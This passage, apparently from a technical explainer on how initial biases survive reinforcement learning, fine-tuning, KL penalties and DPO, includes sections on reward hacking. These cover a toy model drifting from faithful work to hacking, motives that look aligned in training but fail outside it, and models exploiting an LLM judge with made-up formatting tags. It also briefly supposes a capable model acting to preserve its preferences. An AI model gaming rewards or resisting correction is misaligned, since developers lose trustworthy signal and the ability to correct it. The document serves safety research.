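*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves a much more general result. Its agent draws an environment, follows the best policy for that environment long enough to cover most of its discounted future reward, and then draws again. If the true environment is on the agent's countable list, the expected gap between the agent's future reward and the best achievable from its current position shrinks to zero. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) accordingly names Thompson sampling as a remedy for dogmatic priors.

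The theorem covers only how well the agent can do from its current position. If the punishing environment is real, a Thompson sampler will sooner or later leave π and earn nothing from then on. It still satisfies the theorem, because by then no policy could do better. To show that the total loss also grows more slowly than time, Leike and colleagues had to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

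Developers can often explore more safely than an agent acting alone. They can have the assistant give candid answers to a random 2% of users, or show such answers only to paid raters. After 50,000 users, the 2% rule gives about 1,000 ratings, which reduces the prior's weight to about 1%. The learner's beliefs no longer determine which answers get rated, so the earlier results for passive data apply to this sample.

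### How policy-gradient training breaks ties

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model generates answers, a reward function scores them, and a policy-gradient update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model's own probabilities therefore determine which answers are scored. In July 2026, Geodesic, an AI safety organisation in Cambridge, England, published a toy version of this process that omits the usual penalty for departing from the reference policy.

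Each action i has a logit ηᵢ, a number that training can raise or lower, and its probability is

pᵢ = e^ηᵢ / (sum of e^η over all actions)

This is the softmax function. A small rise in ηᵢ adds probability to action i in proportion to pᵢ, and takes the same amount from all the actions in proportion to their probabilities. The average reward changes accordingly, so following its gradient changes each logit at the rate

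pᵢ × (rᵢ − average reward)

where rᵢ is the action's reward. The bracket is the action's advantage.

Suppose two ways of completing a task both earn 1 and start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, while failure earns 0 and has a probability of 0.6. The average reward is 0.4, so both successful methods have an advantage of 0.6. But the first logit rises at a rate of 0.18 and the second at only 0.06, because the model tries the first method three times as often. The log of the ratio between them grows at the rate

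(p₁ − p₂) × advantage

which stays positive as long as the first method leads and failure still has some probability. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, gave the first proof that the ratio between tied best actions keeps growing, and Geodesic gave a shorter one.

The ratio p₁/p₂, which equals e^(−η₂)/e^(−η₁), grows without limit. Barzdukas and colleagues showed that the difference between e^(−η₂) and e^(−η₁) never changes for tied actions, and that the probability of every worse action goes to zero. Since the changes to the logits always sum to zero, the leader's logit must rise without limit as the failing action's logit falls. So e^(−η₁) goes to zero, while e^(−η₂) stays above a fixed positive number.

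Gradient training enlarges the initial lead in such a tie, whereas a Bayesian would keep the prior odds. The enlargement depends on the training rule. The natural gradient, which adjusts each step for how much it changes the probabilities, multiplies each action's starting weight by e^(reward × time), up to normalisation. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, and Barzdukas and colleagues note that it keeps the ratio between tied actions constant.

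Real training also estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started with the two best actions tied ended up favouring different ones, depending on which the model sampled first. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced the differences between runs. A leaning at the end of training therefore doesn't prove there was one at the start, and developers need several runs to tell whether it came from an initial leaning or from chance in sampling.

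Training can't directly reinforce an action that the model never samples. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the developer compares eight attempts at a time. In about 99.2% of these groups, all eight attempts fail and get the same reward, so the group provides no gradient. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a training run whose reward stayed flat for this reason, and recommends starting with tasks the model already sometimes solves.

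### A better action can take a long time to win

If the rewards differ, Barzdukas and colleagues' proof implies that the best action eventually takes over, as long as it starts with positive probability. In Geodesic's example, a model can solve 80% of tasks faithfully, earning 0.8 on average, or hack the reward every time and earn 1. If it starts with 15% faithful attempts, 5% hacks and 80% failures, the faithful logit at first rises more than twice as fast as the hacking logit, because the model makes three times as many faithful attempts as hacks. The table follows the average path from this start with a learning rate of 0.1.

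| Updates | Faithful | Hacking | Failure | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 5% | 80% | 0.17 |
| About 260 | 85% | 10% | 4% | 0.79 |
| About 690 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.88 |
| About 1,360 | 4% | 96% | Under 1% | 0.99 |

The initial bias towards faithful work only delayed the shift to hacking, because faithful attempts lose their advantage once the average reward approaches 0.8, while hacks keep theirs. A developer who stopped after 260 updates would have a mostly faithful model and might wrongly conclude that its good starting point gave it lasting protection. In a small-batch run, a few lucky hacks early on can remove the delay.

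### Two motives that act alike in training

Geodesic also applied the model to motives, meaning internal patterns that lead to actions. The reward depends only on the action, so two motives that produce the same actions get the same reward.

Suppose an ineffective motive completes 10% of tasks, while an aligned and a misaligned motive each complete 90% in training. Outside training, the aligned motive still completes 90%, but the misaligned one completes only 10%. The ineffective motive starts with a weight of 0.6, and the other two split the remaining 0.4 three to one. The ratio between those two weights then follows the same path as in the tie above, but more slowly.

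| Success in training | Ratio of leading to trailing motive | Success outside, if the aligned motive leads | Success outside, if the misaligned motive leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 3 to 1 | 34% | 18% |
| 82% | 8 to 1 | 74% | 18% |
| 89% | 24 to 1 | 86% | 13% |
| 90% | 74 to 1 | 89% | 11% |

The two runs have identical training curves, so you can't tell from the reward which motive is getting stronger. If the misaligned motive is stronger at the start, success outside training ends up lower than it was before training. This is the same identification problem as with honesty and pleasantness, except that training now strengthens the starting bias. A test on tasks where the motives lead to different actions would show which one is stronger. The test should preferably happen early, while the weaker motive still has enough weight for training to recover it.

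### What language-model experiments add

Barzdukas and colleagues observed this kind of selection in language models. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, to answer as each of two characters about half the time. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. The questions under the two labels were identical. After reinforcement learning on A questions only, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B. A 27-billion-parameter model behaved the same way, with accuracy rising from 46% to 92% on A and falling from 44% to zero on B.

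Another version used the language of the model's reasoning instead of the names. The model answered B questions correctly when it reasoned in Chinese and A questions correctly when it reasoned in English. Training rewarded only correct answers to B questions, yet the model also began reasoning in Chinese more often on A questions, up from 40% of the time to 95%, and its accuracy on them fell from 55% to 11%.

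In their experiment with dates, three characters answered questions labelled up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. They made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the training mix. The second and third characters tied on questions labelled 2025, and training on those questions made the second, which had started ahead of the third, the most common at 81%. Further training on 2026 questions, where only the third succeeded, raised the third to 96%. Later data that separates two tied policies can therefore reverse the result, provided the trailing one has not disappeared. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero throughout because none of the characters answered them, so training had no success to reinforce.

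These experiments show that such selection can happen in a language model, but the researchers deliberately built in the competing characters. Naturally trained models may not contain such separate policies, and Geodesic says its toy models don't prove that the same effects occur in language models. The toy results may not carry over because the toy gives each action its own logit, whereas a language model's actions share weights, so reinforcing one answer can change the probability of another that the model has never tried.

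The toy also has only three actions. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compared a model's moves in puzzles before and after reinforcement learning. On easier puzzles, training mostly amplified correct moves that the model already preferred. On harder puzzles, it also brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent and reinforced some incorrect ones. A low starting probability was therefore less of a barrier than one might expect from the toy.

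The toy also doesn't cover training on several tasks at once, which can create its own bias. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner with two actions and two contexts, where each context favours a different action by 0.6 to 0.4. The learner starts neutral, but 80% of the training cases favour the first action. After 800,000 updates, it still preferred that action in both contexts. The paper proves that the learner would eventually use the context, but the bias remained with weight decay, a common penalty that keeps a network's weights small. Splitting the training cases evenly between the contexts prevented the bias. For developers, the balance of training tasks may therefore matter as much as the learner's starting point.

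### Shaping what a model tries early on

If early samples can decide which of several equally rewarded solutions a model learns, developers have a reason to influence those samples. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that they should pay particular attention to the model's motives. Rewards constrain motives less than actions, so developers may be able to steer a model towards good motives without reducing its reward. Training would then be less likely to undo the change. Possible methods include prompts that tell the model how to understand its task, and filters that discard attempts with bad reasoning.

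The essay acknowledges that strong training pressure might overcome these measures, and that a model could learn to describe good motives while other processes drive its behaviour. It calls the existing evidence suggestive, since no experiment has cleanly separated the effect of shaping motives from that of shaping actions. The unequal-reward example also shows that a learner with a good start will eventually shift to an action that earns more. Shaping early exploration therefore looks most promising when actions earn equal reward, and developers still need to fix rewards that favour hacking.

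Geodesic Research is testing how far midtraining and early post-training can prepare a model to stay aligned through later reinforcement learning, and says that nobody has yet seriously measured this effect. It favours acting early because bad habits may be hard to remove once a model has learned them. A sufficiently capable model that understands its training might also choose actions that preserve its existing preferences.

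## Check what training from an existing model holds in place

Developers train reward models and chat models by adjusting an existing model's weights in small steps, not by applying Bayes' rule. A bias in the original weights can persist because the steps don't change the weights that produce it, or because developers penalise the new model for differing from the original.

### Weights that gradient descent leaves alone

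The simplest case is a linear model trained on squared error. Take the assistant whose reward is w₁ × honesty + w₂ × pleasantness, and whose training answers always have both features or neither. Let raters score answers instead of comparing them, and let every honest, pleasant answer get a score of 1. If x is the list of an answer's features, the loss for such an answer is

½ × (w·x − 1)²

and its gradient is (w·x − 1) × x. Each step of gradient descent therefore changes the weights by some multiple of x, which here is (1,1). Both weights always move by the same amount.

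The model starts with a weight of 1 on honesty and 0.4 on pleasantness, so it predicts 1.4, which is 0.4 too high. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step lowers each weight by 0.04 and the prediction to 1.32. Each later step removes a fifth of the remaining error, and training ends at (0.8, 0.2). The sum is now correct, but the weight on honesty is still 0.6 higher than the weight on pleasantness, just as the Bayesian learner with equal prior variances kept its initial difference.

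With more varied data, the total change is a weighted sum of the feature lists in the dataset, so it can't include any direction those lists don't span. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) explain in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that gradient descent therefore ends at the solution closest to the starting weights. In the example, every solution has the form (0.8 + d, 0.2 − d), and its squared distance from the start is 0.08 + 2d². This is smallest when d is zero, which is where training ends. As long as training reaches zero loss, the step size and batch size don't change the end point.

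Training a linear reward model with 4,096 features on 1,000 comparisons leaves its weights unchanged along at least 3,096 independent directions. Another 1,000 comparisons would reduce that number only if the answers in them differed in ways that the first 1,000 didn't cover.

Other training rules preserve different properties of the starting weights. Exponentiated gradient descent multiplies weights, whereas ordinary gradient descent adds to them. In the example, it multiplies both weights by the same factor and ends at about (0.71, 0.29), so it preserves their starting ratio of 2.5 to 1 but not their difference. Adam, a popular optimiser that scales each weight's step separately, can move the weights outside the span of the data, so it may not end at the solution closest to the start. But it still does not change a weight whose gradient is always zero.

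### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, including weights that the data never affect. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.01, each step cuts the difference between the two weights by 0.1%. The difference falls from 0.6 to 0.22 after 1,000 steps and to 0.004 after 5,000, leaving the weights very close to (0.5, 0.5).

Weight decay removes the starting bias, but the data doesn't favour the resulting equal weights either. They come from the decay rule, which pushes weights toward zero. Weight decay also shrinks weights that store useful knowledge, and it may be too weak to matter in a short fine-tuning run. With a learning rate of 0.00001, a decay strength of 0.1 and 10,000 steps, it shrinks the difference between the weights by only 1%.

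### When every rater agrees

Reward models usually minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, a form of logistic regression. If 73% of raters choose an honest, pleasant answer over one that is neither, this loss is lowest when the weights sum to 1. Training from (1, 0.4) then ends at (0.8, 0.2) again.

If all the raters choose the same answer, no finite weights minimize the loss, because larger weights always reduce it further. Statisticians call data separable when some set of weights ranks every chosen answer above the rejected one. Large networks can often separate their whole training set, especially when each pair has only one label.

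Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that from any starting point the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ × log t + remainder

where ŵ is the smallest set of weights that gives every chosen answer a lead of at least 1. For almost all datasets the remainder stays bounded while log t keeps growing, so the direction of the weights approaches that of ŵ wherever training began. Here ŵ is (0.5, 0.5). The table follows the same start with a learning rate of 0.1.

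| Steps (approximate) | Weight on honesty | Weight on pleasantness | Pleasantness relative to honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 40% |
| 740 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 79% |
| 110,000 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 89% |
| 2.4 billion | 10.3 | 9.7 | 94% |

The distance from the final direction shrinks only as 1/log t, while the loss shrinks as 1/t. So a developer who stops training when the loss is tiny may still have a model whose direction depends on where training started.

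The difference between the weights is also still 0.6 in every row. It matters less for most answers as the part that both weights share grows. But a choice between an honest, unpleasant answer and a dishonest, pleasant one depends only on the difference, so the model gives the honest one a 65% chance of being preferred both at the start and after 2.4 billion steps. If the model had started at (0.4, 1), it would favour the dishonest one for just as long.

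### How far this carries over to real networks

In a deep network, the features also change during training, so there isn't a fixed list of directions that never move. Researchers have still extended parts of the theory. For example, *Position* (2026) describes Lyu and Li's result that gradient descent also tends towards a large-margin solution in homogeneous networks, where multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant.

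For squared error, *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) proves the closest-solution result for a linearised network, whose output is treated as a linear function of small changes to the weights. It was unclear whether the result holds for the trained network itself. Linearisation is most accurate near the starting weights, so the theory is probably a better guide to a short fine-tuning run than to pretraining. It suggests that a bias will change little if the network's features for the training answers have almost nothing in common with its features for the answers where the bias appears.

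Low-rank fine-tuning adds a stricter limit. The developer freezes a large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. For any one set of trained matrices, at least 4,080 of the 4,096 independent input directions pass through that layer exactly as before. Training chooses the other 16 directions, so it can still correct a bias that the data clearly expose. Weight decay on the thin matrices has the opposite effect from the one above, because it pulls their product towards zero and so pulls the model back towards its starting weights, biases included.

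Early stopping can preserve a bias even when the data would eventually remove it. Suppose every comparison involves one feature, only one in 100 involves another, and each training step uses the average gradient with a learning rate of 0.1. The error on the common feature falls by about 10% per step and the error on the rare one by about 0.1%. After 1,000 steps, the error on the common feature is almost gone, but about 37% of the error on the rare one remains. More steps or a larger share of comparisons involving the rare feature would reduce it further.

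### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

Developers often also hold a model in place deliberately, with the reinforcement-learning objective given earlier:

average reward − β × D(new policy ‖ reference policy)

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of what the best policy is. Write π(y) for the new policy's probability of answer y, ref(y) for the reference policy's and r(y) for the reward. Define a target policy

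target(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Since r(y) equals β × log exp(r(y)/β), the reward and the penalty combine into a single logarithm, and the objective becomes

β × log Z − β × D(π ‖ target)

The first term doesn't depend on the new policy. The second is zero when the policy equals the target and negative otherwise, so the target is the unique best policy. For any two answers A and B, it follows that

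new odds of B against A = reference odds × exp((r(B) − r(A))/β)

Suppose the reference policy gives a flattering answer 99 times as often as a candid one, and the candid answer's reward is higher by 1. If the model always gives one of these two answers, the best policies are as follows.

| β | Factor in favour of candour | New odds | Share of candid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 36 to 1 against | 2.7% |
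| 0.5 | 7.4 | 13 to 1 against | 7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.5 to 1 for | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 222 to 1 for | 99.6% |

The candid answer overtakes the flattering one only if its reward advantage is greater than β × log 99, or about 4.6β.

More feedback doesn't change these figures, because the reward appears in the formula only once, whereas a log-likelihood adds a term for every observation. A reward model trained on a million comparisons may estimate the difference of 1 more accurately than one trained on a thousand, but the factor is still exp(1/β). Training for longer only brings the policy closer to the same target. The reference policy would fade like a prior only if the developer lowered β in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons.

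In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) drew pairs of answers from two language models and found that the model's own preference within a pair was very often close to 0% or 100%, so odds of 99 to 1 are not unusual. The reward model's preferences were much more even. Answer length may partly explain the extreme odds, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. The odds between whole classes of answer, such as candid and flattering ones, can be less extreme than those between two exact texts.

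Xiao and colleagues argue that the KL penalty causes bias even when the reward model is perfect. If 70% of raters prefer candour, the best policy gives candid answers 70% of the time only when the penalty's weight, β, is 1 and the reference policy is equally likely to give either kind of answer. Replacing KL divergence with another divergence of the same general family doesn't help. Xiao and colleagues instead reward the model for variety, which makes the ideal policy proportional to exp(reward), with no reference term. They kept the reference policy for answers to which it assigns very low probability, because the model otherwise produced unnatural text. On Llama-2-7B, their measure of the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57. Whether a model should copy the raters' split is a separate question, since few people would want flattery in 30% of answers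 because 30% of raters liked it.

### Equal rewards keep the reference odds

If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and the reference odds stay the same. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that lowering β doesn't change these odds. Dymetman gives an example with three correct answers, which the reference policy produces with probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two wrong answers that make up the other half. As β approaches zero, the wrong answers disappear and the correct ones approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, keeping their original proportions.

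The toy model of policy-gradient training in the previous section had no penalty, and the more common answer's lead kept growing. The penalty prevents that growth in principle, but it also prevents a return to even odds. GX-Chen and colleagues address this by giving a bonus to good answers that the reference policy rarely produces. If the reference policy favors one of two equally good answers by 99 to 1 and β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.46 for the rarer answer would make them equally likely.

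A real network usually can't match the target policy exactly, so it may not preserve the proportions. Dymetman compares a policy that is 93% correct and close to the ideal proportions with one that is 98% correct but puts nearly all its probability on a single answer. When β is small enough, the second policy scores better on the objective, so a very weak penalty can produce a model that repeats a few correct answers.

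### Direct preference optimisation keeps the anchor

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and its loss has no visible penalty term. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it by solving the formula for the best policy backwards:

r(y) = β × log[π(y)/ref(y)] + β × log Z

They put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, where only differences in reward matter, so the Z term cancels. The loss for each comparison is then

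−log σ(β × log[π(chosen)/ref(chosen)] − β × log[π(rejected)/ref(rejected)])

The reference policy is now inside the loss. If 70% of raters choose the candid answer, the loss is lowest when

new odds = reference odds × (0.7/0.3)^(1/β)

as Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, also derive for ideal reinforcement learning. From 99 to 1 against, this gives about 48 to 1 in favour of candour at β = 0.1, but a candid share of only 5% at β = 0.5.

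If every label for a pair is the same, as happens when only one person judges it, the odds that best fit the labels are infinite. The reference policy then no longer limits the result, and how much of the starting bias remains depends on when training stops.

In practice, DPO training often stops long before that. The loss starts at log 2, or 0.69, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference. Chen and colleagues proved a theorem which implies that the model in the 99-to-1 example begins to prefer the candid answer only when the loss on that comparison falls below 0.49 at β = 0.1, or below 0.096 at β = 0.5. They also trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on a standard preference dataset. When its validation loss was lowest, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly.

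The formula alone doesn't explain this. On another dataset, Zephyr-7B-DPO gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 42% of pairs, while perfect optimisation would have reached about 99% for a typical β. Most of the gap therefore comes from incomplete training. Chen and colleagues caution that these rankings don't measure the quality of the answers a model writes.

Some methods, such as SimPO, drop the reference policy from the loss. SimPO uses the model's average log-probability per token as the reward. Its training still starts from existing weights, so a bias can persist if training doesn't move the weights in the relevant directions or stops early. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) reports that the choice of method affects how far a model's stances move, even when the comparisons are identical.

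### Two meanings of β

Researchers use β in opposite ways, so a reported value is hard to interpret without the formula. In the convention used here, β multiplies the penalty. Christian and colleagues multiply the penalty by 1/β instead, which makes the best policy proportional to ref(y) × exp(β × r(y)), so a larger β lets the model move further. In the example above, β = 0.1 gives candid answers 99.6% of the time under the first convention and 1.1% of the time under the second. Their paper later defines an implicit reward as β times a log-ratio, which fits the first convention. This inconsistency doesn't affect the paper's rankings, because β only changes the scale of the rewards.

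### Should developers keep the penalty?

The main argument for keeping the penalty is that a reward model's scores become less reliable and easier to exploit as the new policy's answers move away from the kind the reward model learned from. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics and used either a fixed rule or another language model to judge correctness. The table gives the share of test problems each model solved.

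| Source of reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Language model | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

Without the penalty, models learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and made-up formatting tags. When the reward came from a rule that was hard to exploit, the penalty mostly slowed learning. This helps explain why developers differ on whether to use it. Ackermann and colleagues report that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams dropped the penalty for rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability.

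However, the penalty isn't reliable protection. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), none of the β values tested, from 0.001 to 0.1, stopped models from exploiting a weak judge. The penalty also holds back good changes as well as bad ones. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training had made reward hacking less common than in the base model, but raising β to 0.3 cancelled that improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that staying close to a poor reference policy limits how good the result can be.

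Some methods guard against reward errors without tying the model so closely to its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues penalised steep gradients, on the theory that exploitable errors tend to be sharp peaks in the reward, and reached 67.8% without a reference policy (last row of the table). Another method replaces the reference policy with the current model at intervals. In theory, i rounds of this have the same best policy as one round with a penalty of β/i. With β = 0.5, five rounds would raise the probability of the candid answer from 1% to 99.6%, but two equally rewarded answers would keep their original odds relative to each other.

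A developer who keeps the penalty can estimate before training whether a bias will persist. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's answers are candid and the reward model scores them 0.3 higher than the rest. With β = 0.1, the best policy is candid only 17% of the time. If the developer first fine-tunes the reference model on examples until 20% of its answers are candid, the best policy under the same reward and penalty is candid 83% of the time.

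## Test whether a reward model keeps the bias of the model it was built from

Training two reward models on the same data, each from a different base model, can show whether an initial bias has faded.

### The two-start test

1. Choose a value dimension and a set of test answers that differ on it, such as words about achievement and words about relationships.
2. Pick two base models that lean in different directions on that dimension.
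3. Train a reward model from each, using identical comparisons and settings, and save a copy (a checkpoint) every thousand steps or so.
4. Score the test answers with every checkpoint and plot the gap between the two models against the number of steps.
5. Repeat with different amounts of data and with data from another source, and plot the final gap against the number of comparisons.

Each reward model has its own zero point and scale, so it is safer to compare ranks than raw scores. Suppose 1,000 test words are ranked by each model's scores, with rank 1 the best. One model has a median rank of 300 for relationship words and 450 for achievement words, so it favours relationship words by 150 places. The other has median ranks of 400 and 350, so it favours achievement words by 50 places. The difference between the two models' preferences is therefore 200 places.

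The starting gap has to come from the base models' own word probabilities. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, explain that developers usually add a randomly initialized layer to output the reward, so an untrained reward model's scores are meaningless.

Developers should also repeat each run with several random seeds, because chance alone produces some gap. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that reward layers trained the same way on one frozen copy of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, gave substantially different scores to the same answers.

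*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) is a good template for the whole design. It studies cognitive biases, such as judging a treatment differently when its survival rate is given instead of its death rate. The researchers fine-tuned two language models on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds for every combination, and measured 32 biases. They then scored how well the models' bias patterns formed separate groups, with 1 meaning perfectly distinct. The score was 0.104 when they grouped models by base model, 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 at random. The base model therefore mattered more than the data, but even the base-model groups overlapped heavily.

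### Ten public reward models

Christian and colleagues began with ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, all trained by other developers. Six were built on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2. Each model scored one-word answers to 54 versions of a question about the best or worst thing ever. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for two dimensions of value: agency, which covers individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, which covers relationships ("love", "friends").

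When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. The differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The effect size was 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. For two bell curves that far apart, a random draw from the higher one is higher than a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time.

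On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included more communion words than agency words for both groups of models, but the gap was larger for the Gemma-based models. Their top ten included five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

The reversal is important evidence that the scores reflect values, because a model that only favoured familiar words would rank them highly as both the best and the worst thing. Christian and colleagues also tested five moral themes, and only words about care showed a clear reversal. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the two families differed in the same direction on both kinds of question, so those results are harder to interpret as reflecting values.

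The public models also differ in other ways. Three of the four Gemma-based ones have 27 billion parameters, while the Llama-based ones have 3 to 8 billion. Comparing them can reveal a gap, but it takes controlled training to show that the base model causes it.

### Tracing the gap back to pretraining

Christian and colleagues next checked the probabilities that two of the base models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers. The same pattern appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions and the earlier pretrained versions, so the leaning existed before reward model training.

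They also searched the models' shared vocabulary for the largest differences, without choosing the words in advance. The log of the ratio between two models' probabilities can serve as an implicit reward, as in DPO, but it exaggerates differences between words that neither model would ever say. They therefore weighted it by the average probability:

score = ½(p + q) × log(q/p)

Here p is the word's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. A word with p = 0.4 and q = 0.1 scores −0.35. A junk token with p of one in a trillion and q of one in a billion has a log ratio of 6.9, but its score is almost zero.

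For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest among 85,517 tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion). The difference generally grew with model size, so there is little reason to expect larger base models to agree more.

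It is less clear what in pretraining causes the difference. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a model that differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. They trained five reward models from each copy on the same data. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar kinds of answers. But when two reward models from different copies scored the same 16 outputs, their top-scoring outputs differed more than half the time. Chance in pretraining can therefore make reward models disagree, but it is less likely to explain a difference that recurs across two whole model families.

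### A gap that narrows and then levels off

For the controlled test, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on Skywork v0.2, a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons. They trained both with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), described in the previous section, at a rank of 32. Each run took 9,578 steps, covering the data twice in batches of 16.

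The gap was widest at the first checkpoint, after 1,000 steps, and narrowed over the first four checkpoints. The Gemma-based model raised its ranking of agency words such as "choice", while the Llama-based model raised communion words such as "families". The rankings levelled off about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained. By then each model had seen roughly 50,000 of the 77,000 comparisons, so the gap stopped shrinking before the models ran out of new comparisons.

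Training still seemed to be having some effect on the models themselves. Christian and colleagues compared each checkpoint's ranking of tokens with the final one, and their figures imply that about one pair of tokens in eight changed order after step 4,000 in the Llama-based model, though much of this may have been reshuffling among tokens that make no sense as answers.

They varied the amount of data by training on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a separate dataset, Unified Feedback. The final gap was smaller with more data, and mitigating it took about 100,000 comparisons. The source of the data made little difference.

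I would not be safe to treat 100,000 as a general threshold.

 

The figure depends on the base models. A third reward model, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, leaned towards communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the Llama-based model did not narrow during training on Skywork, and remained after training on 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback.

The runs also don't show whether extra comparisons or extra training closed the gap between Gemma and Llama. Every run made two passes over its data, so training on 13,000 comparisons took about 1,600 steps and training on 106,000 took about 13,000 steps. Training on the 13,000 comparisons for 16 passes would match the larger runs' step count without adding data. If the gap stayed wide, the extra comparisons must have mattered.

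### What can hold a gap open

A plateau has several possible causes, and each calls for a different extra run.

| Possible cause | Extra run | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Few comparisons bear on the value | Give those comparisons more weight | The gap shrinks |
| No comparisons bear on the value | Add new ones that do | The gap shrinks, although reweighting had no effect |
| Low-rank training | Train all the weights | The gap shrinks at a similar training loss |
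| A decaying learning rate | Continue at a constant rate | The gap starts shrinking again |
| A regulariser | Set its strength to zero | The gap shrinks |

The easiest way to test the data is to reweight it. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reweights the same Skywork dataset. It estimates how each comparison affects a reward model's performance on parts of a benchmark, turns the estimates into weights and retrains the model. The paper targets surface cues, but a developer could replace the benchmark with a set of questions about agency and communion. If the dataset has no relevant comparisons, retraining may leave the bias unchanged, and the developer needs to collect new ones. For example, raters could compare advice to accept a promotion far away with advice to stay near family.

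Low-rank training could preserve a bias if the added matrices were too small to store what the model needs to learn from the data. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, learning slowed when low-rank adapters (LoRA) ran out of capacity, but otherwise LoRA matched full fine-tuning. Capacity is unlikely to be the problem here. Each choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so the Skywork labels contain at most about 77,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million trainable parameters.

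LoRA may still keep a model closer to how it was before training. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, even when both perform equally well on the new task, though in some settings it forgets more. A fair comparison needs a separate learning rate for each method, since Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning. Christian and colleagues used a rate of 0.00001 for their reward models, but 0.0002 when they used LoRA to teach Gemma to answer with words about authority. A higher rate is therefore an easy first thing to try.

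The learning rate often falls towards zero during a run, so late steps are tiny. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound in which the influence of the starting weights shrinks by a factor of 1 − ημ per step, where η is the learning rate and μ measures the loss's curvature. The total shrinkage therefore depends on the sum of the learning rates over all steps.

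| Schedule | Share of the summed learning rate used by then | Gap left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 33% | 13% |
| Straight line to zero | 56% | 29% |
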